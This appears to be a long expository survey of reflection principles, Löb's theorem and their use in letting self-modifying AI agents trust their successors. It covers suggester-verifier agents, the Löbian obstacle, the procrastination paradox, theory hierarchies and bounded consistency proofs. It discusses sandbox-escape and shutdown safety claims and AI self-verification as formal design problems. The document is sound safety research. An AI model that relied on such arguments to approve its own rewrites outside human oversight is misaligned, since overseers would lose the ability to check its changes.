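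Uniform reflection follows from these rules. For any string p, T proves "if p is a proof of X, then X", because T proves X if p is a proof of X, and otherwise T proves that p is not a proof of X. Someone can therefore add all these conditionals to T as axioms without changing what T proves. The second rule then commits them to the general statement that, for every string p, if p is a proof of X, then X. The same argument works when X contains a number n, which gives uniform reflection. But the second rule already contains most of the conclusion, because T can prove every instance of a general statement without proving the statement itself.

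### Grounds that stop at the theory

Dean objected in 2015 that some grounds for accepting a theory justify that theory and nothing stronger. He called such theories epistemically stable and gave two examples, which Brauer examines.

The philosopher William Tait argued that finitism, Hilbert's elementary standpoint, justifies exactly the theorems of primitive recursive arithmetic. It therefore cannot also justify reflection for that theory, because the theory cannot prove its own reflection principle. Brauer replies that, on Tait's own account, a finitist can accept each axiom but cannot grasp the theory as a whole, because that takes a general concept of a function. The finitist therefore has no description of the theory that a commitment to its soundness could refer to.

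The other example is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA contains exactly the arithmetical truths that people can perceive from their grasp of the natural numbers. Seeing that PA is consistent also requires the concept of a proof in PA. Brauer concedes this point. A very intelligent animal might reason correctly from the axioms of PA without having any concept of proof, and it would not be committed to reflection. Brauer therefore restricts the thesis to creatures that have that concept.

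People who build verifiers know what a proof is, so neither example describes them. Dean's objection still matters to them because they may accept a theory based on its record. Suppose an engineer trusts T because mathematicians have used it for decades without finding a contradiction. If PA is consistent, no one would ever find a contradiction in PA* either, although it wrongly proves that the shutdown routine cuts the power. A record without contradictions is therefore evidence for Con(T), and so for T's universal claims, but it is much weaker evidence for T's existence claims. To trust those, the engineer needs a reason to think the axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, such as an understanding of why induction works.

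### Levels of reflection

Someone who doesn't want to assume full reflection can assume reflection only for a limited class of statements. Arithmetic can define truth for each level of complexity separately, so "if T proves a statement at this level, the statement is true" can be stated as a single axiom.

For universal claims, this axiom is equivalent to Con(T). Walsh (2021) notes in *An Incompleteness Theorem via Ordinal Analysis* that even a weak theory of arithmetic can prove the equivalence. Gödel's second theorem therefore also implies that a consistent T cannot prove that all its universal theorems are true.

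Reflection for existence claims is Σ1-soundness written as an axiom. It also covers mixed claims such as "every request gets a response", because it applies to each request separately. In the same way, reflection for Σ2 claims, which have the form "for some x, every y passes the check", covers Π3 claims, which put "for every z" in front.

*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) also describes a consistency test for each level. Reflection for existence claims holds exactly when T stays consistent no matter which true universal claim is added to it. If PA is consistent, PA* fails this test, because "Search never halts" is then a true universal claim that contradicts PA*. For Σ2 claims, the test uses true Π2 claims instead, and so on.

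| Reflection for | What it requires of T | Safety claims it supports, if T proves them |
|---|---|---|
| Universal claims (Π1) | T is consistent | "No run ever escapes"; "every request gets a response within 200 steps" |
| Existence claims (Σ1), and so Π2 claims | T is consistent with every true universal claim | "The shutdown routine cuts the power"; "every request gets a response" |
| Σ2 claims, and so Π3 claims | T is consistent with every true Π2 claim | "From some point on, the agent never breaks the rule"; "after every fault, the system returns to a safe state and stays there" |
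| All statements of arithmetic (full uniform reflection) | T meets the tests at every level | Any property of the system that arithmetic can express |

Each row includes the ones above it. Adding a deadline to a claim in the second row moves it to the first. The recovery claim in the third row can also move to the first if engineers specify both how soon the system must recover and how long it must then stay safe.

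Adding one of these principles to T also makes new theorems provable. For the second row, Walsh describes a computable function that differs from every function T can prove to always give an answer. T proves that "this function always gives an answer" is equivalent to reflection for Π2 claims. With that principle as an axiom, engineers can therefore prove that some programs finish, which they could not prove in T alone.

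### Repeating the step

If T is Σ1-sound, then adding Con(T) to T gives a consistent theory. If the new theory were inconsistent, T would prove its own inconsistency. That is a Σ1 sentence, so it would be true because T is Σ1-sound. But an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including false Σ1 sentences, so T would not be Σ1-sound, which contradicts the assumption.

The enlarged theory, T₁, cannot prove Con(T₁), but the reasons for adding Con(T) seem to apply equally to Con(T₁). In 1939 Alan Turing studied what happens when such additions are repeated. T₂ is T₁ plus Con(T₁), T₃ is T₂ plus Con(T₂), and so on. A program can list the axioms of all these theories together, so their union is another theory, T_ω, and the next step is to add Con(T_ω). The process continues through the infinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers.

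Turing showed that any true universal claim has a proof in some sequence of this kind. He hoped that iterating local reflection would do the same for Π2 claims, but Feferman proved that it does not. In 1962 Feferman showed that iterating uniform reflection is enough to prove every true statement of arithmetic. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives two new proofs of this result and reports that Feferman's construction needs at most ω^(ω^(ω+1)) repetitions.

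It may sound as though anyone willing to keep reflecting could eventually prove any safe sandbox safe. The difficulty is that a consistency statement depends on the program that lists the theory's axioms, and two programs can list the same axioms without anyone being able to tell. A simplified version of Turing's method shows how this matters:

1. Let X be "no run ever escapes the sandbox". Write a program that lists the axioms of PA and, in between, tests more and more runs of the sandbox. If it ever finds an escape, it adds 0 = 1 to the list.
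2. If X is true, the program lists exactly the axioms of PA.
3. PA proves that if the listed theory is consistent, then X is true, because an escape would have put 0 = 1 on the list.
4. So PA plus "the listed theory is consistent" proves X.

If the sandbox is safe, the new axiom is true and looks like a harmless statement that PA is consistent. But knowing that the program lists only PA's axioms requires already knowing that no run escapes the sandbox. Turing put a test of this kind into the description of an infinite stage, and Feferman used the same technique.

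*On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that Feferman himself stressed that these results have limited epistemic significance. Uniform reflection proves every arithmetical truth along some paths through the ordinals, but none of these paths has even a Σ¹₁ definition, and Σ¹₁ definitions can describe far more than programs can. Walsh (2020), in *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis*, describes the same problem for consistency proofs that use induction along an ordinal. Logicians can usually recognise a contrived description of an ordinal, but nobody has defined "natural" precisely enough to exclude every contrived description.

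A common restriction is to use a stage only after an earlier stage has proved that the new stage's ordinal is well-ordered. This excludes descriptions that nobody has reason to trust, but it gives up completeness. According to Halbach, starting from PA and iterating uniform reflection under this restriction gives the same arithmetical theorems as a particular stronger theory, and Gödel's theorems apply to that theory too.

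Repeated reflection can end in contradiction. Halbach starts with PA and adds a truth predicate that can apply to sentences containing the word "true", along with axioms for how truth behaves with "not", "and" and "every". For example, the negation of a sentence is true exactly when the sentence is not. The resulting theory proves nothing new about numbers. Halbach then adds the statement that all its theorems are true, and repeats this step. After any finite number of repetitions, every arithmetic statement the theory proves is still true. But the union of these theories is ω-inconsistent, like PA*, and repeating the step once more makes it inconsistent.

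Halbach calls this the overthinking objection. If the implicit commitment thesis were true, anyone who accepted the harmless-looking starting theory would be committed to a contradiction. A defender can reply that the starting theory was never reasonable, but must then explain what makes a theory reasonable. PA without the truth predicate doesn't have this problem, because if its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, so is its reflection principle, and so is the reflection principle for the theory extended with that one.

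Halbach suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion". People imagine a structure that fits the axioms, or silently adopt a theory of truth, and use it to sketch a proof of soundness. They then forget the extra assumption and think that soundness was part of accepting the axioms. This seems right about how people come to trust PA, and it doesn't make their trust unreasonable. But a safety argument should state reflection as a separate assumption and give reasons for it, rather than treat it as part of accepting the axioms.

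### Consistency as a series of separate claims

Artemov denies that a consistency proof has to come from outside the theory. Instead of the single formula Con(PA), he would express PA's consistency as a series of separate claims: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on. His November 2026 paper *Provability of Consistency* argues that PA can prove its own consistency in this sense. Gödel's theorem shows only that PA cannot prove Con(PA), which in a non-standard structure also covers infinite numbers that never code real proofs. *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (Artemov 2025) concludes that Con(PA) is a stronger claim than the consistency of PA. A mailing-list post with the same main title as the 2026 paper objects to Artemov's reading of consistency.

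Proving these claims one at a time never finishes the series. Artemov therefore asks for what he calls a selector proof, which he developed in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024). It consists of a program that takes any number n and produces a proof of the nth claim, together with a single proof in PA that the program always succeeds. For the consistency of PA, the program works as follows:

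1. Given a derivation d in PA, find a limit on the complexity of the formulas in it.
2. Construct a definition of truth for formulas up to that complexity.
3. Prove in PA that every axiom used in d is true by this definition and that the rules preserve truth, so every line of d is true.
4. Since 0 = 1 is not true by this definition, d does not prove it.

More complex derivations need stronger definitions of truth, and so more of PA's induction axioms. Gadsby has shown that if some finite set of axioms were enough for all the proofs the program produces, PA could prove Con(PA). *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends the construction to ZF, a standard set theory, and to many other theories.

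Critics accept the mathematics but question whether it proves consistency. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, pointed out that a weak theory can prove "for every n, T proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" even when T is PA plus the axiom 0 = 1. This is because T can verify each case by checking n if it is consistent, and proves everything if it is inconsistent. Heck later quoted Artemov's reply that he had introduced this notion only to contrast it with his real proposal.

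In the 2026 paper, Artemov describes a selector that uses Heck's trick, and rules it out by requiring the program to come from a genuine mathematical argument that the theory is consistent. He adds that people who hold the standard view make a similar judgement when they reject Rosser's contrived definition of provability. The comparison is fair, but his requirement means that the formal proof alone is not evidence of consistency, since a checker would accept a proof of the same form for an inconsistent theory. The evidence comes from the informal argument, and step 3 of that argument will persuade only people who already accept PA's axioms.

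Gadsby, who takes no side on the philosophical question, proved that PA has a selector proof of the series of cases of a universal claim exactly when PA proves that Con(PA) implies the claim. So there is a selector proof that run 0 does not escape, run 1 does not, and so on, exactly when there is an ordinary proof that no run escapes, assuming Con(PA). For PA's own consistency, the condition holds trivially, because PA only has to prove "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent". Gadsby notes that the selectors this result supplies are not of the kind Artemov accepts, but the result still sets an upper limit on what selector proofs can prove. It implies, for example, that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA plus Con(PA).

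Selector proofs of consistency also do not rule out false existence claims. Grobner's theorem covers every theory in the language of arithmetic that extends PA and whose axioms a program can list. PA* is one of these, so it has a selector proof of its own consistency even though it also proves that it is inconsistent and that the shutdown routine cuts the power.

According to Artemov, his result removes a perceived logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves, because a formal system can certify the consistency of its actual derivations. But certifying a derivation that someone already has is easy, since anyone can read the last line and see that it isn't 0 = 1. Trusting the checker in general requires the step from "T proves each case" to "every case holds", which is uniform reflection. Grobner places selector proofs just below uniform reflection and says that they provide no general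 way to infer truth from provability. An agent can manage without one if it reads each proof before acting on it, but not if it has to decide now whether to trust proofs that another system will find later.

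## The view that an agent must be able to trust its successors

An agent that rewrites its own code has to decide whether to rely on proofs that its next version will find. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A new version is worth installing because it will find actions that the current one would miss, so the current version can't approve it by working out what it will do in every situation. It needs a general argument that the successor will act only when it has proved an action safe, and that any action it proves safe is in fact safe. The second claim is a reflection principle for the successor's theory.

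Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares later named such reasoning "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter character would do. MIRI's *New report* (2015) argues that it is worth studying because agents that can improve themselves may come to far surpass human intelligence, which makes it vital that the resulting agents are aligned with human interests. On this view, the agent must be able to use a verifier's reliability as a premise in its own proofs, even if its designers already have good reasons to trust the verifier.

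### The suggester-verifier agent

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, work through the problem for a simple agent with three parts:

- The fallback policy gives a default action for each observation, such as "do nothing".
- The suggester is a capable program that nobody fully trusts. It proposes another action, together with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's.
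- The verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the default one.

The designers can argue as follows that this agent never does worse than its fallback policy:

1. The agent takes either the default action or an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. If it takes the default action, it does exactly as well as the fallback policy.
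3. If it takes a proposed action, that action really is at least as good, because T is sound.

Soundness enters at step 3. The designers are reasoning about T from outside, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop them from assuming it.

Now suppose the suggester proposes installing a new version of the agent, with a better suggester and its own fallback policy. The proof that this is at least as good as the current default action needs three premises:

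- Installing the new version means that it will choose the next action. (Fallenstein and Soares also allow for some probability that outside events break the agent first.)
- If the new version always used its own fallback policy, the outcome would be at least as good as under the old one.
- The new version always does at least as well as its own fallback policy.

The first two premises concern the environment, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that T proves them. To prove the remaining one, T needs uniform reflection for T′, the new version's theory, even though the designers have just shown the same thing about the original agent. From the new version's code, T can prove that it will either take its default action or act on a valid proof in T′. T must also prove that if T′ proves an action to be at least as good as the default, then it is. This must hold for every action and observation,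 which is why the reflection must be uniform.

If the new version keeps the old theory, T′ is T. By Löb's theorem, T then proves "if T proves that this action is at least as good as the new fallback policy, it is" only if T already proves that the action is at least as good. Proving this conditional for every action would therefore require T to prove that every action, including the most harmful, is at least as good as the fallback policy. Giving T an axiom that asserts uniform reflection for T itself, including that axiom, makes T inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle, and it applies even when the new version is an exact copy of the old one. The verifier rejects the proposal and the agent takes its default action, so the failure is harmless, but the agent can't make changes that its own designers can see are safe.

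### Gödel machines

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback policy is to keep running as a Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares point out that it can't use its designers' argument to approve another Gödel machine with the same theory, although it could approve one with a weaker theory.

The machine also has trouble assessing what its current code would do if it kept running, which the target theorem requires. If its theory A were inconsistent, the searcher could find a proof in favour of any rewrite, and by luck it might choose the best one. Since A can't prove its own consistency, it can't rule this out, so it can't prove by a general argument that a particular rewrite is strictly better than continuing. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still holds because it covers only the rewrites that the machine makes, but it would also hold for a machine that made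 none.

Some rewrites avoid the obstacle. If A proves that the new code will behave exactly like the old, the two have equal utility whether or not A is reliable, which is enough for the relaxed target theorem with ≥. In a small enough world, A could also prove that a rewrite is strictly better by simulating both futures in full. But the machine would then have to predict every action of its successor, which a general argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

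### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky found an example of what goes wrong when an agent does trust itself, and described it in a December 2013 workshop note listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing it will face the same choice at the next step, with the same code. It reasons, "If I do nothing now, then at the next step I will either press the button or have a proof that it will still get pressed later. Either way it gets pressed, so I can safely do nothing." The agent repeats this reasoning at every step and never presses the button.

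In the suggester-verifier agent, pressing the button is the default action. An agent with uniform reflection for its own theory can prove that its next version will do at least as well as pressing, so it can prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing now. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot prove this, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox, and warn that a fix for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

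The formal details of proof matter little here. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* derives the same behaviour for agents that use probabilities instead of proofs. Commenters on that post doubted that the problem could arise in real life, because it requires an infinite future. With a deadline, the last version of the agent can't pass the task on, so it presses the button. Discounting also helps, because it makes a later press worth less than pressing now. A consistent theory strong enough to prove this can't also prove that waiting is as good.

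One commenter suggested discounting but was unsure that people would want it. Discounting implies that, for some finite time t, a wonderful civilisation that lasts for t steps and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts for ever. Even if one accepts this, the paradox is still a useful test for proposed repairs, because it shows that a seemingly harmless axiom about trust leads to a specific false prediction.

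### A finite ladder of theories

The simplest repair is to give the agent a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus uniform reflection for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that whatever T₆ proves is true, so it can repeat its designers' argument and approve a successor that uses T₆. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses ZFC and can no longer repeat the argument. All these theories are consistent if, as set theorists commonly assume, there is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the sets below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC.

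Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory because each rewrite moves the agent one step down the sequence, to a theory that proves less. Starting with T_ω, which combines all the theories Tₙ, doesn't help. An agent that uses T_ω can approve a successor that uses any Tₙ, but n is finite, so only finitely many more rewrites are possible after that.

However, engineers could start at T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ instead of T₇. One reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), compiled when the grant-maker was assessing MIRI's work, considered this kind of solution easier but less satisfying than the ones MIRI was pursuing. If designers can limit the number of rewrites in advance and accept the stronger axioms, the ladder meets all the argument's requirements.

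### Infinite sequences with full reflection

An agent that may rewrite itself without limit needs an infinite sequence of theories in which T₀ proves reflection for T₁, T₁ proves it for T₂, and so on. If each Tₙ is defined in the obvious way, as PA plus reflection for Tₙ₊₁, the theories are inconsistent. They all have the same form, so T₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ therefore proves reflection for itself, and by Löb's theorem it proves everything.

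*Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* (Stiennon, 2013) gives a neater proof. The definition is circular, since each theory refers to the next, but corresponding theories in any two sequences that satisfy it prove the same theorems. A sequence of inconsistent theories satisfies the definition, because a theory that includes reflection for an inconsistent theory is itself inconsistent. So every sequence that satisfies the definition consists of inconsistent theories.

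Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided this by adding a condition, so that the axiom of Tₙ reads "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true". PA can verify the condition for each particular n, so Tₙ still proves reflection for Tₙ₊₁. But PA can't prove that the condition holds for every n, because this would prove that ZFC is consistent. T₀ can therefore no longer raise all the indices at once, and the theories are consistent if ZFC is.

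These theories are also unsound. T₀ proves that if the condition held for every n, then T₀ could raise the indices and derive a contradiction. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, and so that ZFC is inconsistent. This is the same kind of mistake as PA*'s theorem that Search halts. *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) reports that Albert Visser constructed a sequence of this kind in 1988, and that his theories also prove false existence claims.

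Stuart Armstrong and Fallenstein showed that if each theory in an infinite sequence proves full reflection for the next, the theories are unsound, so no cleverer condition would have made such a sequence sound. A short proof uses the button. Let agent n press the button unless Tₙ₊₁ proves that some later agent presses it, and let F(n) be the statement "agent n or a later agent presses the button".

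1. Tₙ proves that if agent n doesn't press, then Tₙ₊₁ proves F(n + 1).
2. Tₙ also proves reflection for Tₙ₊₁, so it proves that if agent n doesn't press, F(n + 1) is true. Either way F(n) is true, so Tₙ proves F(n).
3. This holds for every n. In particular Tₙ₊₁ proves F(n + 1), so agent n doesn't press.
4. No agent ever presses the button, and so every theory in the sequence proves a falsehood.

The proof assumes that the language of arithmetic can describe the sequence, as a commenter on *Results from MIRI’s December workshop* pointed out. This restriction doesn't matter for AI, since an agent has to be able to work out which theory its successor will use.

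The same commenter thought such sequences could never be useful, because a single theory could replace the whole sequence. T₀ does prove everything the later theories prove. If T₁ proves X, then T₀ proves that T₁ proves X, and X follows by reflection. The same holds further along the sequence. Fallenstein replied that an agent using T₀ can approve a successor that uses T₁ but not one that uses T₀, so an agent that wants successors needs the weaker theories too.

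### Sound theories that pass on universal claims

Paul Christiano and Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories by requiring each theory to prove only that the next is consistent. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines Tₙ as PA plus the axiom "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". This axiom keeps Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's condition but replaces full reflection with consistency. As before, PA can prove the condition for each n, so Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁).

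The proof that these theories are consistent takes a detour through the possibility that ZFC is not:

1. Suppose, reasoning within ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent. Then some smallest number n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC.
2. For this n the condition fails, so Tₙ proves only what PA proves. Tₙ₋₁ is then equivalent to PA plus Con(PA), and each earlier theory adds one more consistency statement, back to T₀. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent.
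3. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
4. Now suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC can verify the contradiction, so by line 3 it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent.

So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. Each later theory is consistent if the one before it is, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and that it isn't. The axioms that the theories add to PA are therefore true, so the theories are sound.

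Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it also proves that any universal claim provable in Tₙ₊₁ is true. This is enough for an agent whose goal is a universal claim. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", which qualifies if a finite computation can settle whether the world still exists at time t. An agent with this goal can approve a successor that will act only on proofs in the next theory, and the series of rewrites never has to end. The theories get weaker, but after some point they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength.

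Fallenstein and Soares adapt this result to agents that maximise utility. They assume that each time step yields between 0 and 1 units of utility and that later steps have smaller weights, so the total is finite. "Action a is at least as good as the default" then means that for all times s and t, a's utility up to s, plus the most it could gain afterwards, is at least the default's utility up to t. If a program can calculate the utilities and weights as exact fractions, each case can be checked in finitely many steps, and the statement is a universal claim. A suggester-verifier agent with such a utility function can therefore pass on its guarantee of never doing worse than the default.

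This approach doesn't give an agent a general reason to trust its successor's proofs that something will eventually happen. Each Tₙ adds a single true universal claim to PA, and by a known result that Łełyk and Walsh use, no such consistent theory proves that PA is Σ1-sound. Tₙ therefore can't prove that existence claims proved in Tₙ₊₁ are true. If the successor proves that the shutdown routine will cut the power, its predecessor has no general reason to rely on that proof. Adding a deadline to the claim solves the problem in the usual way.

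### How much trust can continue for ever

Logicians had known about sequences like Christiano and Fallenstein's for decades. Łełyk and Walsh credit the original result to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Solovay, and describe what happens when each theory must prove something stronger about the next. They call a theory n-consistent if it remains consistent after adding any true Πₙ statement. This is equivalent to Σₙ-soundness, so a 2-consistent theory is sound for Σ₂ claims, such as "from some point on, the agent never breaks the rule".

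Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh showed that there is a computable infinite sequence of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 1-consistent. "Eventually" guarantees can therefore pass down an infinite line of successors, though not by Christiano and Fallenstein's construction. Pakhomov and Walsh also showed that no such sequence exists for 2-consistency. The button argument already implies this for theories that extend PA, because it uses reflection only for Σ2 claims. "Agent n presses" is the universal claim that no string is a certain kind of proof, so "some agent presses" is a Σ2 claim.

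Łełyk and Walsh describe a construction that explains how the sequence for existence claims avoids the paradox. Tₙ gets the axiom "Tₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent" only after a check on the first n proofs in a stronger theory. Whenever one of these proves an existence claim, such as "this program halts", the check runs the program until it halts. If the stronger theory is Σ1-sound, all the checks succeed, but some take extraordinarily long because the theory can prove that very slow programs halt.

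Delays of this kind are unavoidable. Suppose PA could prove that some formula bounds, for every n, the length of Tₙ's proof that Tₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent. Then we could repeat the button argument with agents that search only slightly beyond this bound. Each agent's decision would be a finite computation, "some agent presses" would be an existence claim, and every theory would prove it even though it is false. Successors can therefore pass on "eventually" guarantees forever only if the later ones have an enormous amount of time. The early checks are easy, because small numbers don't code proofs of anything interesting, but the finite ladder works just as well for a limited number of rewrites.

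Łełyk and Walsh's own theorems concern sequences that no program can list. Some such sequences exist for 2-consistency, depending on how one describes the sequence in arithmetic, but they are of little use to an agent that has to calculate which theory to give its successor.

### An implementation in higher-order logic

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented some of these ideas in a working proof assistant in 2015. They used HOL, a system for higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as individual objects. According to an external reviewer for Open Philanthropy, they built a copy of HOL's logic inside HOL, along with a tool that automatically proves reflection theorems about the copy. If a statement can be proved in the copy by assuming that there are n inaccessible cardinals, the statement is true, provided that there are n + 1 of them. This gives a finite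 hierarchy in which each level assumes one more inaccessible cardinal than the level below. The reviewer believed it was the first system to support such a hierarchy of any chosen height in a general-purpose proof assistant.

The implementation also covers what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called parametric polymorphism, a way for an agent and its successors to share one theory. The theory includes a symbol k for an unspecified whole number. One axiom states that if k is above zero and the theory proves X, then X holds with k − 1 in place of k. Suppose each version of the agent may act only on a proof that no harm will occur in the next k steps. When the successor has such a proof, the current version can conclude that no harm will occur in the k − 1 steps after the rewrite. Together with its own step, this covers the required k steps. The theory holds for any value of k, so people outside it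 can take k to be as large as they like.

Another of Open Philanthropy's reviewers described a test problem for this approach, in which an operating system can rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the new part of a solution but didn't build the system. The external reviewer noted that there was no case study of self-updating software, and apparently no program inside HOL that could check a successor's proofs. In a response that Open Philanthropy published, MIRI agreed with the reviewer's overview and said that Kumar was leading a follow-up project, which was going slowly because of "rough edges in HOL".

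### Agents that do not act on proofs

Two of the reviewers for Open Philanthropy doubted that any of this would matter for real AI. One expected agents to reason by rules of thumb, using logic where it helped, and thought they were unlikely to run into problems with the foundations of logic. The other expected that nobody would be able to prove strong claims about practical AI systems, and that their reliability would have to be tested by experiment. This reviewer also thought that an agent could judge its own reasoning by the kind of evidence that people use, such as its past record, and cited Christiano's Arbital essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. According to the essay, the key difficulty is that an agent cannot formally believe that "anything that I believe is true".

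The prediction about rules of thumb was right, since today's agents run on language models. Fallenstein and Soares had already conceded that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. But they argued that it is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and that a self-improving system would probably use it whenever it needed very high confidence in a property of its next version. A long series of rewrites requires such confidence. If each of a million rewrites has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the chance that at least one will corrupt them is about 63%.

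The suggester in a suggester-verifier agent can use any kind of reasoning, because only the verifier requires a proof. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes this design for software that modifies itself. A language model, a person or a search program suggests a change and supplies evidence for it, and a small trusted gate accepts or rejects it. In the paper's main example, the software is an interpreter that can alter its own rules for running programs, and the gate requires a Lean proof that every program that already worked will still give the same result. The gate accepts a change that makes a number act as multiplication, so that "(2 3 4)" gives 24, because this expression previously had no meaning. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

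Amin's system avoids the Löbian obstacle because Lean's kernel stays in place. Each proposed change comes with its own proof, and no change has to include a proof that the gate's future decisions will be right. People outside the system can reason that if every accepted change preserves the old results, so does any series of them. The gate's acceptance rules can also change, but only if another gate one level up approves.

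A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a later call for researchers to work on successor trust, suggested a similar compromise for AI in general, which was to keep a "fixed meta level" and let everything below it become very powerful. The commenter still thought work on the Löbian obstacle was important for AI that improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. Such an agent may want to replace the kernel or build a separate system with its own kernel, and then it needs a reason to believe what the new kernel will accept.

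## The view that self-trust should be bounded or probabilistic

An agent can't prove that everything its own theory proves is true, but it may not need to. It could trust only the proofs it has time to find, or accept high confidence instead of certainty. Some proposals keep formal proof but limit its scope, others use probabilities, and some recent systems run tests instead. Each approach needs another premise to replace soundness.

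### No short contradictions

Suppose that neither an agent nor its successors will ever write a proof longer than n symbols. The agent then needs only the finite consistency statement Con(T, n), "no proof of 0 = 1 in T has n symbols or fewer", rather than Con(T), which covers proofs of every length. Gödel's second theorem doesn't stop a consistent T from proving Con(T, n), because the proof can check every string of up to n symbols. By the same method, T proves a bounded form of reflection for any particular X and n: "if X has a proof of at most n symbols, then X". Either such a proof exists, in which case T proves X, or the check proves in T that there is none.

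A proof that checks every string is far too long, since even an alphabet of two symbols gives about 10³⁰¹ strings of length 1,000. In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether T has much shorter proofs of Con(T, n), and Pavel Pudlák later found that it often does. Pudlák (2016) explains in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* that many theories T, including PA and ZF set theory, have proofs of Con(T, n) whose length is at most a polynomial in n. Like Artemov's selector proofs, the method uses a definition of truth for formulas of limited complexity, but all its definitions and intermediate proofs have to be short.

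Friedman had already shown that the proofs need at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0. Pudlák narrowed the range to between roughly n/log² n and a constant multiple of n, for one proof system and theories with finitely many axioms. In that setting, ruling out a contradiction among proofs of a given length takes a proof of nearly that length.

This limits what an agent can delegate. If its successor proves that no run ever escapes the sandbox, Con(T, n) rules out only escapes early enough that the successor's proof and a step-by-step proof of the escape total at most n symbols. To cover a sandbox that runs for 10¹⁵ steps, n must exceed 10¹⁵. By Pudlák's lower bound, the proof of Con(T, n) then needs at least about 400 billion symbols, ignoring constant factors.

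The proof also doesn't give the designers any new evidence, since an inconsistent T would prove the same statement. They still have to assume that T is consistent. The finite statement only gives the agent a premise it can use in its own proofs.

*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers someone who doubts PA but accepts some other principles of reasoning. If she can prove from those principles that PA has no contradiction of feasible length, that should convince her that there is no point in looking for one. But if a conjecture of Pudlák's is right, any such proof may rule out only contradictions much shorter than itself.

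An agent also seems to need much more computation when its successor uses a stronger theory. For T plus Con(T), the known general method is brute force, which gives proofs of exponential length. Pudlák conjectures that T has no polynomial-length proofs in this case. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) also states a slightly weaker conjecture, that nobody can construct such proofs in polynomial time, which would be just as bad for an agent. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) notes that proving Pudlák's conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve.

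Freund and Pakhomov found a natural way to strengthen PA such that PA can partly verify the stronger theory with proofs of moderate length. They divide PA into levels according to how complex the properties in its induction axioms are. "Slow consistency" is the statement that level x is consistent whenever a certain enormously long computation on x finishes. PA can't prove this statement, but it can prove, with proofs of length polynomial in n, that PA plus slow consistency has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. The result also holds for a slow version of reflection, which proves that some programs always finish when PA alone can't. An agent that uses PA could therefore vouch, up to a fixed proof length, for a successor with a somewhat stronger theory, whereas each successor on the finite ladder of theories had to be weaker.

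### Arithmetic without multiplication

The logician Dan Willard kept the consistency claim for proofs of every length and weakened the arithmetic instead. Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, calls a theory self-justifying if it proves its own consistency and is in fact consistent. The first condition is easy to meet, because, as Stephen Kleene had noted, one can add to any theory an axiom that states, "There is no proof of 0 = 1 from this theory together with this sentence." But for most theories, the result is inconsistent.

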